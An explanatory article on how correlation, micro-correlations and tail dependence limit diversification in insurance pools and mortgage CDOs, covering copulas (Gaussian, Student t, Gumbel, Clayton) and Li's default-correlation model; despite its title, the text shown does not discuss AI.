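# Tail dependence and the failure of diversification in financial crises, catastrophe insurance and defenses against AI threats

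## What does diversification promise, and when does it hold?

Diversification means spreading money or exposure over several risks so that better outcomes in some offset bad outcomes in others. Investors diversify by holding many securities, and insurers by selling fire policies to thousands of households, whose houses will not all burn in the same year. If the risks are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the rest, a large enough pool of uncertain losses becomes nearly predictable. If losses tend to occur together, the benefit shrinks, and the people running the pool may not notice until a very bad year. The financial crisis of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic each caused several kinds of loss at once. Insurers, banks and governments therefore need to know how far they can rely on pooling in the worst events, which are the ones that can ruin them.

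### A simple insurer

An insurer charges a fixed sum, called the premium, and promises to pay the policyholder if a specified loss occurs. The cause of an insured loss, such as fire, flood or theft, is called a peril. A class of insurance is called a line of business, and one line may cover several perils. The *UCAA Line of Business Matrix* of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, lists lines such as fire, private flood, crop and homeowners insurance.

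*Risk and Insurance* (Anderson and Brown, 2005), a study note for actuarial students, gives the example of a car owner who each year has an 80% chance of no accident, a 10% chance of a 500 repair, an 8% chance of a 5,000 repair and a 2% chance of having to replace the car for 15,000. The expected loss is 750. The standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically fall from the expected value, is 2,442, more than three times the expected loss. Few people would worry about losing 750 a year, but many would worry about losing 15,000.

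If an insurer covers 100 such owners, whose accidents are independent, expected claims are 100 times as large, at 75,000, but the standard deviation is only ten times as large, at 24,418, because some owners' good years offset others' bad ones. The standard deviation therefore falls from 3.26 times expected claims to 0.326 times. Pooling makes total claims easier to predict but doesn't prevent accidents. Policyholders will pay somewhat more than their expected loss to exchange an unknown cost for a known one.

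The number of policies matters a good deal. Anderson and Brown suppose that the insurer adds 30% to the premium for expenses and unexpected claims. With 100 policies the addition comes to 22,500. Even if the insurer has no expenses and can use all of it for unexpected claims, that is less than one standard deviation of the claims. With 10,000 policies the addition would be more than nine standard deviations, and a shortfall would be extremely unlikely.

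Diversification depends on losses being independent. Anderson and Brown list "reasonably independent" losses among the conditions for an insurable risk, and give the example of an insurer asked to cover every store in one area against fire. One fire could spread to the other stores, leaving the insurer with many large claims from a single event.

### A simple investor

The investor's version of the problem goes back to the economist Harry Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952). Markowitz pointed out that an investor who cared only about expected return would never have a reason to diversify, because the best choice would be to put everything into the one security with the highest expected return. Since sensible people do diversify, they must also care about the spread of possible returns. Markowitz measured that spread by the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

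An earlier proposal was to divide the money among all the securities with the highest expected return and rely on the law of large numbers. Under this law, which also underlies the car insurer's pool, the average of many independent outcomes settles close to its expected value. Markowitz argued that the law does not apply to securities because their returns move together too much, so "diversification cannot eliminate all variance." A portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size that mixes railways with utilities, mines and manufacturers, because firms in the same industry are more likely to do badly at the same time.

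Correlation measures how closely two returns move together. Each return deviates from its expected value by some amount, and the covariance is the expected value of the product of the two deviations. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between -1 and 1. At 1, the two returns, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and at -1 on a falling one. Independent returns have a correlation of 0, but a correlation of 0 does not prove independence.

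### The limit on pooling

How much does correlation cost? Suppose that a pool holds n risks of equal size, each with standard deviation s, and that every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their total has two parts. Each risk contributes its own variance, s², which makes n terms. Each risk also has a covariance of rs² with each of the n - 1 others, which makes n(n - 1) terms. The variance of the total is therefore

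ns² + n(n - 1)rs².

The average is the total divided by n, so its variance is this sum divided by n². Taking the square root gives

standard deviation of the average = s × √(1/n + (1 - 1/n)r).

The 1/n part is the luck of individual risks, and it fades as the pool grows. The part with r does not fade. As n increases, the expression approaches s√r and never falls below it. Here are the results for pools of different sizes, as multiples of s:

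| Risks in the pool | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.316 |

With 100 independent risks, the standard deviation of the average is 0.10s. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, which most people would call weak, it is 0.33s, and adding more risks cannot bring it below 0.316s. Pooling 100 risks still removes two thirds of the original uncertainty, and the first ten alone remove over half, but a ten-thousandth policy reduces it by almost nothing. For the 100 car owners, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard deviation of total claims from about 24,000 to about 81,000, which is more than the claims the insurer expects to pay.

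Real risks differ in size and in how strongly they are correlated, so the limit becomes the average covariance between pairs instead of rs². Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, called this the "law of the average covariance". A large pool cannot consist entirely of risks that strongly offset one another. Two risks can have a correlation of -1, but the common correlation in a pool of n equal risks cannot be lower than -1/(n - 1), because the variance of the total would then be negative.

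The limit on diversification increases the capital an insurer needs, which is the owners' money that backs the policies in a bad year. Cummins (2005), in *Should the Government Provide Insurance for Catastrophes?*, assumes that losses follow a normal distribution and that the insurer holds enough capital to keep its chance of insolvency below a target. The capital required is then a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of total claims. If the risks are independent, capital per policy falls toward zero as the insurer grows, although total capital still rises. If the risks are not independent, capital per policy falls only to a level that depends on their average covariance. For 10,000 of the car owners above and a 0.5% chance of insolvency, this method gives capital of about 63 per policy under independence and about 1,990 with a correlation of 0.1, against an expected loss of 750. Capital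 is costly to hold, and past some point the premium needed to cover that cost is more than anyone will pay for the insurance.

One remedy is to look for independent risks over a wider area. Cummins describes a market such as US personal car insurance as "locally insurable" because the risks are many, moderate in size and close to independent. By contrast, one tornado outbreak in the American Midwest can hit many of the same company's policyholders, but tornado damage there has no obvious connection to tornado damage in Australia. A company that insures both can average the losses. This is a large part of the case for reinsurance, which the NAIC describes as "insurance for insurance companies" and in which an insurer pays a reinsurer to take over some of its losses. Reinsurers can also buy cover for themselves, which is called retrocession.

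Governments also pool catastrophe risks. In *Increasing countries' financial resilience through global catastrophe risk pooling*, Ciullo, Strobl and colleagues (2023) argue that existing pools may achieve less than they could, because each accepts members from only one region and nobody designed them to maximize diversification.

Investors in the securities markets can share losses that are too large for reinsurers, but their capacity is also limited. Cummins cites a 1995 estimate that a severe earthquake in Tokyo could cost $2.1 trillion to $3.3 trillion, or 44% to 70% of Japan's annual output, and doubts that even the world's securities markets could fully diversify such a loss.

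### Small correlations in large pools

However, distance does not guarantee independence. El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, links fires in Australia and floods in California, even though they look like an ideal pair for a reinsurer. Kousky and Cooke (2009) give this example in *The Unholy Trinity*, a study of disaster losses. They call positive correlations so small that they easily escape notice "micro-correlations", and show that these correlations grow when risks are added together.

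Take two separate pools, each of N policies, and let every pair of policies have correlation r, whether the two belong to the same pool or not. There are N² pairs with one policy in each pool, so the covariance between the two totals is N²rs². Each total has the variance found above, Ns² + N(N - 1)rs². Dividing one by the other gives the correlation between the pools:

Nr / (1 + (N - 1)r).

If single policies correlate at 0.01, two pools of 100 policies correlate at about 0.50, and two pools of 1,000 at about 0.91. The correlation rises even though the policies are the same, because pooling averages out individual luck and leaves mostly the small component of risk that all the policies share. At this scale, an insurer that swapped half its book for half of another's to diversify would take on much the same risk it gave up.

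Kousky and Cooke looked for the effect in claims on the US National Flood Insurance Program from 1980 to 2006, adjusted for local income growth. Across 500 random pairs of counties, the correlation between claims averaged 0.04, and for 91% of the pairs it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they compared the summed claims of 100 random counties with those of 100 others, the average correlation rose to 0.23. With 500 counties in each group, it was 0.71. When they replaced the claims with independent random numbers, summing counties produced no such rise. *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence* (Cooke, Kousky and Joe, 2010) reports a steeper rise in crop insurance, from 0.13 for single counties to 0.88 for sums of 100.

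With r set to 0.04, the formula gives 0.81 for sums of 100 counties, but the measured figure for flood claims is 0.23. In the formula, r is the average covariance divided by the average variance, whereas 0.04 is a plain average of pairwise correlations. The two can differ widely when some counties' claims vary far more than others'. Working backward from 0.23 gives a ratio of about 0.003. If anything, this makes the danger harder to spot, because the ratio that matters may be even smaller than the average correlation an analyst would think to calculate.

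Even a slight correlation between policies can sharply raise the price of insurance. Kousky and Cooke imagine an insurer with 10,000 homeowners' policies, each with a 1% chance of a total loss in a year, that must keep its chance of insolvency to 0.5%. If the policies are independent, it has to charge 1.26 times the expected loss. A correlation of 0.001 between policies raises the multiple to 1.85, and one of 0.01 raises it to 3.58. In their model of a risk-averse homeowner, buying cover at 1.26 times the expected loss makes sense if the house is between about 38% and 99% of the owner's wealth. At 1.85 the range narrows to between about 76% and 98%, and at 3.58 buying makes sense for nobody. Some people who go without disaster insurance may therefore be choosing rationally.

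The last of those multiples is probably too low because it assumes that total claims follow a normal distribution. At a correlation of 0.01, their standard deviation is as large as their expected value, so a normal distribution would imply a one-in-six chance of negative claims. An exponential distribution with the same expected value and standard deviation has no negative outcomes and would put the multiple at 5.3. How much an insurer needs for its worst years therefore depends on the shape of the distribution far from the average as well as on the standard deviation.

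### Three ways in which pooling disappoints

Micro-correlations are one member of the "unholy trinity" in Kousky and Cooke's title. The others are heavy tails, which they call "fat tails", and tail dependence. The tail is the extreme end of a probability distribution, which contains the rare, large losses.

A single risk has a heavy tail when very large losses are far more likely than under a normal distribution, so that one loss can outweigh everything else in the pool. Tail dependence is a relation between risks in which one tends to be extreme when another is, however high the threshold for "extreme" is set. Flood and wind damage, for instance, are often only weakly related, but a severe hurricane brings both. Micro-correlations are faint correlations between risks that need not involve extremes, and they are harmful because they add up across a large number of policies.

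A pool can suffer from any of these without the others, and Kousky and Cooke stress that heavy tails and tail dependence have no general connection. The pooling formula deals well only with micro-correlations. It requires s to be finite, which it isn't for some heavy-tailed losses. It also reduces all dependence to r, an average over good years, ordinary years and disasters. Two pools can have the same n, s and r, and so the same standard deviation, even if losses in one coincide mildly all the time while losses in the other hardly coincide until a year when nearly everything fails.

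## What is tail dependence, and why can correlation miss it?

To tell two such pools apart, we need a measure that uses only the bad years. Suppose an insurer covers flood and wind damage, and this year's flood losses reach a level expected only once in 100 years. The chance of a 1-in-100-year wind loss in the same year is 1% if the two perils are independent, and 100% if their worst losses always coincide. The correlation between the two losses doesn't determine this chance, because it is calculated from all years, and in at least 98 of every 100 years, on average, neither loss is extreme.

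The coefficient of tail dependence makes the question precise. Pick a small probability q, such as 1%. Each risk has a level that it exceeds with probability q, which might be $50 million for flood and $400 million for wind. Let λ(q) be the chance that wind losses exceed their level in a year when flood losses exceed theirs. Now raise both levels, so that q shrinks toward zero, and see where λ(q) goes:

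upper coefficient = limit, as q → 0, of P(wind above its level | flood above its level).

The risks are tail dependent if the limit is greater than zero. If it is zero, joint extremes become ever rarer relative to single ones. This is the case for independent risks, where λ(q) equals q. Swapping flood and wind doesn't change λ(q), because both exceed their levels with the same probability.

The lower coefficient is the same limit at the other end of the distribution, where both quantities fall below thresholds that each has probability q of falling below. The tail that matters is the upper one for an insurer who records losses and the lower one for an investor who records returns.

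### How correlation goes astray

Suppose Z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two losses equal e^Z and e^(4Z). Both rise with Z, so the worst year for one is always the worst year for the other, and the tail dependence coefficient is 1, the highest possible. Yet their correlation is only 0.014, because correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and the second loss is the fourth power of the first.

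*Tail Dependence of Factor Models* gives the general rule that changing the marginal distributions (the distribution of each risk alone) usually changes the correlation, even if the dependence between the risks stays the same. An analyst with heavy-tailed losses may therefore compute a tiny correlation for risks that are almost perfectly dependent.

High correlation can also be mistaken for tail dependence. Two normally distributed risks with a correlation of 0.9 move together closely in ordinary years, but their tail dependence coefficient is zero.

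### Separating the risks from their dependence

Statisticians avoid the first of these problems by stripping out the marginal distributions. They replace each loss with its percentile, the share of years in which the loss is no larger. A flood loss worse than those of 99% of years becomes 0.99, whether it cost $50 million or $5 billion. Every risk then has the same marginal distribution, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and any pattern that remains between the percentiles is dependence. A copula is the function that describes this pattern. If U and V are the percentiles of two risks, their copula is

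C(u, v) = P(U ≤ u and V ≤ v).

For independent risks C(u, v) = uv, so that both are in the milder half of their range in a quarter of all years.

The mathematician Abe Sklar published the central theorem about copulas in 1959. It works in both directions. Any joint distribution splits into its marginal distributions and a copula, and any copula can join any marginal distributions into a valid joint distribution. If F and G are the marginal distribution functions of X and Y, which give the probability that each risk is at or below a given value, the joint distribution function is

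H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y)).

An insurer can therefore estimate flood losses from flood records and wind losses from wind records, then choose a copula to combine them, as modelers of storm damage often do. But the insurer cannot tell which copula is right by studying the two sets of records separately.

*Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) notes that the copula is unique if the marginal distributions are continuous but may not be if they are discrete. Many insurance losses are partly discrete. If a car owner has no accident in 80% of years, for example, there is no natural way to rank those years against each other, so several copulas can fit the same joint distribution.

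Both tail coefficients follow from the copula alone. The chance that both risks fall in their lowest q is C(q, q), and dividing by q gives the conditional probability. For the upper tail, the chance that both exceed their levels is 1, minus the chance that the first does not, minus the chance that the second does not, plus the chance that neither does, which the subtraction has counted twice. Hence

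lower coefficient = limit of C(q, q) / q,

upper coefficient = limit of [2q - 1 + C(1 - q, 1 - q)] / q.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) and many other texts define the coefficients this way. F and G don't appear in either formula, so rescaling a loss or giving it a heavier tail leaves the coefficients unchanged.

### Four copulas

The Gaussian copula, which banks and rating agencies used to value mortgage securities before 2008, is the dependence structure of a joint normal distribution. For two risks, its only parameter is a correlation r. The statistician Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960 that the copula's tail dependence coefficient is zero for any r below 1.

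To see why, suppose that two normally distributed risks have correlation r, and that one of them lies h standard deviations above its mean. The other then lies on average rh standard deviations above its own mean. To reach h as well, the part of it that the first risk does not explain must be h × √((1 - r)/(1 + r)) of that part's own standard deviations above average. With r = 0.5, that is about 1.3 standard deviations at the 1-in-100 level and 1.8 at the 1-in-1,000 level. This distance keeps growing with h, so the chance that the second risk is also extreme falls toward zero.

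The Student t copula starts with two normal risks and divides both by the same positive random number S. In most years S is near 1 and has little effect, but when S is close to zero, both risks become much more variable. Very large values of either risk come mostly from those years, when the other risk is also likely to be large. S acts as a common driver, a condition that raises the probability of several losses at once. Financial analysts would recognize a low S as a burst of market volatility.

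A second setting, the degrees of freedom ν, controls how much S varies, with low values of ν meaning more variation. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the coefficient, which is the same in both tails:

2 × T(-√((ν + 1)(1 - r)/(1 + r))),

where T is the distribution function of a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With r = 0.5 and ν = 4, the square root is 1.29, T is 0.127 and the coefficient is about 0.25. Even with r = 0 the coefficient is 0.08, so two uncorrelated risks can be tail dependent. The shared S can make them both large even when it gives no clue to whether they will move in the same direction.

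Both of these copulas treat gains and losses alike. The Gumbel and Clayton copulas do not. *Copula Analysis of Risk* (2025) writes them, for two risks, as

Gumbel: C(u, v) = exp(-[(-ln u)^θ + (-ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with θ ≥ 1,

Clayton: C(u, v) = (u^(-θ) + v^(-θ) - 1)^(-1/θ), with θ > 0.

In each, a higher θ means stronger dependence. Setting u = v in the Gumbel formula reduces it to u raised to the power 2^(1/θ). For u = 1 - q and small q, this is roughly 1 - 2^(1/θ) × q, and substituting that into the formula for the upper coefficient gives 2 - 2^(1/θ). At θ = 2 the coefficient is 0.59. The Gumbel copula has no lower tail dependence.

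The Clayton copula is dependent in the lower tail only. When q is small, q^(-θ) is so large that the -1 in the formula is negligible, and C(q, q) is about 2^(-1/θ)q. The lower coefficient is therefore 2^(-1/θ), or 0.71 at θ = 2. This makes the Clayton copula a candidate for stock returns that have extreme losses together but not extreme gains. The Gumbel copula is a candidate for insured losses.

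### The same correlation, different extremes

In *The Devil Is in the Tails*, Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) show how much the choice of copula can matter when everything else is the same. They drew 5,000 pairs of values from each of two joint distributions, one with a Gaussian copula (r = 0.7) and the other with a Gumbel copula (θ = 2). In both, each variable on its own was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation was about 0.7. When plotted, the Gaussian points formed an ellipse, while the Gumbel points formed a teardrop that narrowed toward the high values.

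Both variables exceeded 2 in 43 pairs of the Gaussian sample and 70 pairs of the Gumbel sample. Both exceeded 3 in one Gaussian pair and five Gumbel pairs. The difference between one and five could be luck, but the exact probabilities show the same pattern. On average, samples of this size would contain about 37 Gaussian and 67 Gumbel pairs beyond 2, and about 1.1 and 4.0 beyond 3. Such pairs are 1.8 times as likely under the Gumbel copula at a threshold of 2, and 3.4 times as likely at a threshold of 3.

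Donnelly and Embrechts also computed Kendall's rank correlation, which does not depend on the marginal distributions. For two years picked at random, it is the chance that the same year was worse for both risks minus the chance that each risk was worse in a different year. It was about 0.5 for both samples. Replacing ordinary correlation with rank correlation therefore does not solve the problem, because two joint distributions can have the same rank correlation and still differ in their extremes.

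### Joint probabilities at levels planners face

The limit of λ(q) describes dependence as events become infinitely rare, but an insurer might plan for a 1-in-100-year or a 1-in-1,000-year loss. At such levels, λ(q) can be far from its limit. *Tails of Copulas*, a paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society, recommends using functions that describe how concentrated a copula's tails are. These functions give more detail than a single number but are simpler than the full copula.

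The table below gives the chance that two risks both exceed their own 1-in-20, 1-in-100 or 1-in-1,000 levels. All four copulas have a Kendall's rank correlation of one third, so that the comparison is fair. For the Gumbel and Clayton copulas, the table shows the tail in which each is dependent.

| Copula | Coefficient | Both beyond the 5% level | Both beyond the 1% level | Both beyond the 0.1% level |
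|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Gaussian, r = 0.5 | 0 | 1 in 82 | 1 in 773 | 1 in 18,400 |
| Student t, r = 0.5, ν = 4 | 0.25 | 1 in 59 | 1 in 348 | 1 in 3,800 |
| Gumbel, θ = 1.5, upper tail | 0.41 | 1 in 46 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 2,420 |
| Clayton, θ = 1, lower tail | 0.50 | 1 in 39 | 1 in 199 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Perfect dependence | 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

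At the 5% level, the Gaussian and Student t copulas are not very different. Joint events happen once in 82 years under the Gaussian and once in 59 years under the Student t. At the 0.1% level, they are almost five times as frequent under the Student t. The choice of copula therefore matters little to a household budgeting for an ordinary bad year, but it matters a lot to a reinsurer that has to survive the worst year in a thousand.

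A tail dependence coefficient of zero does not imply independence, a distinction that Malevergne and Sornette (2001) stress in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*. In the Gaussian row, the coefficient is zero, but joint events at the 0.1% level are still 54 times as frequent as they would be if the risks were independent. At the 5% level, the Gaussian λ(q) is 0.24, about the same as the Student t copula's limit.

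Confusing a copula's upper and lower tails can cause a larger error than choosing the wrong copula family. The Clayton copula in the table gives a joint 1-in-100 event once in about 5,050 years in its upper tail, but once in 199 years in its lower tail. Someone who fitted it to returns and then applied it unchanged to losses would greatly underestimate the risk of large joint losses.

All these figures use the same level of rarity for both risks, so a year with a 1-in-200 flood and a 1-in-50 windstorm doesn't count as a joint 1-in-100 event. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (2016) warns that for some copulas extremes cluster at unequal levels of rarity like these, and the usual coefficients then understate tail dependence. The paper proves that the coefficients don't understate it for the Gaussian copula.

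### What the separate probabilities leave open

Suppose that an analyst knows how likely each of two events is and nothing about how they are related. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet's bounds give the range of possibilities:

max(u + v - 1, 0) ≤ C(u, v) ≤ min(u, v).

The upper bound holds because two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower bound is above zero only if the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, which forces some overlap. Two events that each have a 10% probability can therefore coincide with any probability from 0 to 10%, and that probability is 1% if they are independent.

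The expected number of events is 0.2 a year anywhere in that range. But for an insurer with enough capital to pay for only one event, the chance of failure in a year could be anything from 0 to 10%. Expected losses, the usual basis for a premium, don't reflect this difference.

Knowing how often each pair of events occurs together doesn't determine how often three or more will. Suppose three events each have a 10% chance of occurring in a given year, and each pair occurs together in 1% of years, as it would if the events were independent. The probability that all three occur in the same year could still be anything from 0 to 1%, compared with 0.1% if they were fully independent. The correlation between each pair would be zero in every case, even if all three events occurred together ten times as often as under independence.

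### Why data rarely settle the matter

λ(q) can be estimated as the share of one risk's extreme years in which the other risk was also extreme, but annual records are short and contain few such years. Forty years of data contain about two 1-in-20 years for each risk, so the estimate will usually rest on about two years. If the other risk was extreme in neither of them, the estimate is 0, and if it was extreme in one, the estimate is 0.5.

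The chance that forty years pass without a single joint 1-in-20 year is 61% with the Gaussian copula in the table, 50% with the Student t copula and 41% with the Gumbel copula. Forty years without one would therefore be unsurprising under any of the three. To distinguish the Gaussian from the Student t by counting joint 1-in-20 years, a test would need about 5,300 years of data to have a 90% chance of detecting the Student t and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the Gaussian.

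Analysts can work around this, but each method has drawbacks. They can lower the threshold and count 1-in-5 years, which are more common, but λ(q) at that level may be a poor guide to its value at more extreme levels. They can also fit a copula to the whole record, so that ordinary years help determine its parameters. This needs far less data, but the estimates for extreme years then depend on the chosen formula, and a fit dominated by mild years can look good even if the formula is wrong in the tail.

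Even daily prices from financial markets may not be enough to choose between copulas. Malevergne and Sornette found that a Gaussian copula was compatible with the data for most of the pairs of currencies and large stocks they tested, but they could not reject a Student t copula either if it had enough degrees of freedom.

### Correlations that change over time

The calculations so far hold the correlation fixed, but in markets it changes, which makes it harder to distinguish copulas with tail dependence from those without it. Manner and Segers (2009), in *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas*, studied a Gaussian copula whose correlation varies randomly from one period to the next. The tail dependence coefficient is still zero as long as the correlation stays below 1, but at finite thresholds joint extremes are much more common than under a Gaussian copula with the same average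 correlation.

This happens because the chance of a joint extreme rises faster and faster as correlation increases. Suppose the correlation is 0.1 in half of all years and 0.9 in the other half, averaging 0.5. At the 1% level, λ(q) is 0.02 in the low-correlation years and 0.54 in the high-correlation years. The average is 0.28, more than twice the 0.13 that a constant correlation of 0.5 would give.

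This mixture produces joint exceedances of the 5%, 1% and 0.1% levels about once every 56, 356 and 4,500 years, compared with 59, 348 and 3,800 years for the Student t copula in the table, which has a coefficient of 0.25. The two are nearly the same at the levels planners use. Manner and Segers show that if the correlation can also come arbitrarily close to 1, λ(q) falls toward zero so slowly that distinguishing such a copula from a tail-dependent one is "virtually impossible" in practice.

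They then tested what happens when an analyst overlooks the changing correlation. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 1,000 observations each from a Gaussian copula with a varying correlation, and fitted a Student t copula with a constant correlation to each. In the case with the most variation, the fitted copulas overstated λ(q) by only 0.03 on average at the 1% level, which the data could inform. But their tail dependence coefficients, which are the limit of λ(q) in the extreme tail, averaged about 0.30, when the true value was zero.

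Real markets gave similar results. Manner and Segers fitted both kinds of model to stock and currency returns, and estimated the chance that one market suffers a fall of a given rarity when the other does. For monthly British and American stock returns from 1974 to 2008, the estimates were:

| Model | Once-a-year fall | Once-a-decade fall | Once-a-century fall | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant correlation | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
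| Varying correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Under the model with a coefficient of zero, the chance of a shared once-a-century fall is thus three times as high as under the model with a positive coefficient. Both estimates are extrapolated from 34 years of data, so neither deserves much confidence. But anyone who compared only the coefficients would wrongly pick the model with the positive coefficient as the more cautious one.

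Manner and Segers consider the limit of little use for whole markets in any case, since it corresponds to both markets falling to zero. They conclude that the Gaussian copula is more attractive than its reputation suggests, as long as users let the correlation vary. Such a model is hard to estimate, because its joint extremes come mainly from the periods of highest correlation. A user has to estimate how frequent those periods are and how close to 1 the correlation gets. If the periods are rare, a few decades of records may include only one or two of them, or none.

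## How did pools of risky mortgages come to be rated safe before 2008?

Before 2008, banks turned large numbers of risky home loans into securities that rating agencies rated almost risk-free. The ratings were sound only if the loans would rarely default together. Many of the loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers fell short of the usual credit standards. Subprime lending had begun on a large scale only in the 1990s, so its records covered a period when house prices rose almost continuously.

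Agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch grade debt from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB. Investors call anything lower "junk", and many investment managers are allowed to buy little or none of it. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) cites an estimate that about 60% of the world's securities made from pooled debt were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

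### Pooling and tranching

A bank that wants to sell its mortgages moves them into a separate legal entity, which issues securities and pays their holders out of the borrowers' repayments. The securities are divided into tranches that differ in priority, so some carry less than the average risk of the pool and others carry more. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, the middle or "mezzanine" tranche absorbs the next, and the senior tranche loses money only if losses exceed the other two combined. A security built this way from loans, bonds or other debt is called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO.

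Coval, Jurek and Stafford explain the method with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A pool of the two bonds issues two $1 claims. The junior claim pays only if both bonds survive, while the senior claim pays unless both default. If defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1% chance of failing (0.1 × 0.1), a tenth of the chance for either bond. The junior claim has a 19% chance of failing. Expected losses on the two claims total 20 cents, the same as on the two bonds, so tranching only redistributes the risk.

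How much risk it moves depends on the correlation between the defaults. If each bond defaults with probability p and the correlation is r, the probability that both default is

p² + r × p(1 - p).

If p is 10%, the chance of a loss on the senior claim is 1% when r is 0, 2.8% when r is 0.2 and 10% when r is 1. In the last case, the senior claim is no safer than the bonds.

Larger pools produce more safe claims. With three independent bonds and three claims, the senior claim fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the junior one 27.1%, so two thirds of the money is in claims safer than the original bonds. A bank can also repeat the process with the claims that are hard to sell. Two junior claims from separate two-bond pools each fail 19% of the time. If the bank pools them and issues a new senior claim that fails only if both do, the new claim fails 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%, of the time.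 Bankers call a CDO made from tranches of other CDOs a CDO-squared.

### What happens when the estimates are wrong

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each to see how far errors in the inputs could change the ratings. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and would repay half its face value if it defaulted. They set the default correlation at 0.20 within a pool and at zero between pools. In each pool, the junior tranche took the first 6% of losses, the middle tranche took losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche, with 88% of the money, took any losses above 12%.

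Coval and colleagues rated each tranche by comparing how often it lost money in the simulation with the historical default rates of rated corporate bonds. The underlying bonds would have been rated BB, just below investment grade. The senior tranches were rated AAA, and the middle tranches, which lost money in 2.07% of cases, were rated BBB. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it into tranches at the same points. Its middle and senior tranches, which made up 94% of this pool of BBB claims, were both rated AAA.

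They then changed one input at a time:

| Tranche | Original inputs | Correlation of 0.60 | Default probability of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, middle | BBB | B | CCC |
| CDO, senior | AAA | BBB | A |
| CDO-squared, middle | AAA | C | Too low to rate |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA |

Payoffs changed less than ratings in the original CDOs. With a default probability of 10%, the expected payoff fell by 8% for the middle tranche and by only 0.01% for the senior tranche. The senior tranche still lost its AAA rating, because the whole investment-grade scale covers annual default rates from 0.02% to 0.75%, so raters must estimate very small probabilities precisely.

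The expected payoff of the CDO-squared's middle tranche fell by 25% when the correlation rose to 0.60, and by 50% when the default probability rose to 10%. The cause is the pooling that had made the tranche look safe. Since the 40 pools are independent, the average loss on their middle tranches is highly predictable. With the original inputs it is below 1%, and the new middle tranche starts to lose money only at 6%. When the default probability doubles, the average loss rises to about 8%. Diversification still keeps losses close to their average, which is now above the 6% threshold.

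### What happened to real securities

Most mortgage CDOs were built from tranches of other pools, like the CDO-squared in the simulation. Banks first pooled mortgages and sold tranches of the pool, called mortgage-backed securities. The BBB tranches were hard to sell, so banks put them into CDOs. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, quotes a banker as saying, "So we created the investor." CDOs eventually bought nearly all the BBB tranches on the market. The rating agencies accepted the argument that pooling these tranches would diversify the risk, since successful loans in one part of the country should offset losses in another.

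Earlier CDOs combined mortgages with aircraft leases, mobile home loans and mutual fund fees. Several of these assets did badly after the dot-com crash and the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the FCIC, many in the industry concluded that the variety was part of the problem, because no manager could be an expert in so many fields. They turned to subprime and other nonprime mortgages, which had a good record and which they believed they understood. They then relied on diversification among mortgages rather than across different kinds of debt.

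When house prices fell across the country, borrowers defaulted in many regions at once. Coval and colleagues report that an index of 20 BBB mortgage-backed securities made from loans of early 2007 fell from a high of 98.35 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. A CDO that held such securities had almost no chance of surviving. The rating agencies cut to junk 27 of 30 AAA tranches of CDOs that Merrill Lynch had underwritten in 2007. That year, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debt, and 14% of those it had first rated AAA.

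### Li's model

Analysts needed a way to calculate how often many loans or bonds would default together. The method that became standard is usually credited to David X. Li, who worked at the risk-modeling firm RiskMetrics. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, modeled the time until a company defaults the way life insurers model the time until a person dies. Earlier researchers had mostly studied whether two companies would default within the same year, which helped little with a ten-year contract. Li proposed estimating the distribution of each company's default time from the market prices of its debt, then joining these distributions with a copula.

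Li described several copulas but used the Gaussian one in the numerical examples. Li also showed that CreditMetrics, an existing risk system, already relied on this copula, though not under that name.

In the version most widely used, each company i has an asset value

Aᵢ = √ρ × Z + √(1 - ρ) × eᵢ.

Z is the state of the economy, which affects every company, and eᵢ is the luck of company i alone. Z and all the eᵢ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Company i defaults within the period if Aᵢ falls below a threshold chosen to give the right default probability, p. The correlation between any two companies' asset values is ρ.

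Once Z is known, the remaining luck is independent, and each company defaults with probability

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) - √ρ × Z) / √(1 - ρ)],

where Φ is the normal distribution function. If p is 5% and Z is two standard deviations below its mean, about 10% of companies default when ρ is 0.04, and about 26% when ρ is 0.30. An analyst can run through the possible values of Z and find out how often each tranche would lose money. The calculation is fast and needs only one number for dependence, which helps to explain why, as Donnelly and Embrechts report, all three main rating agencies had adopted the model by the end of 2004.

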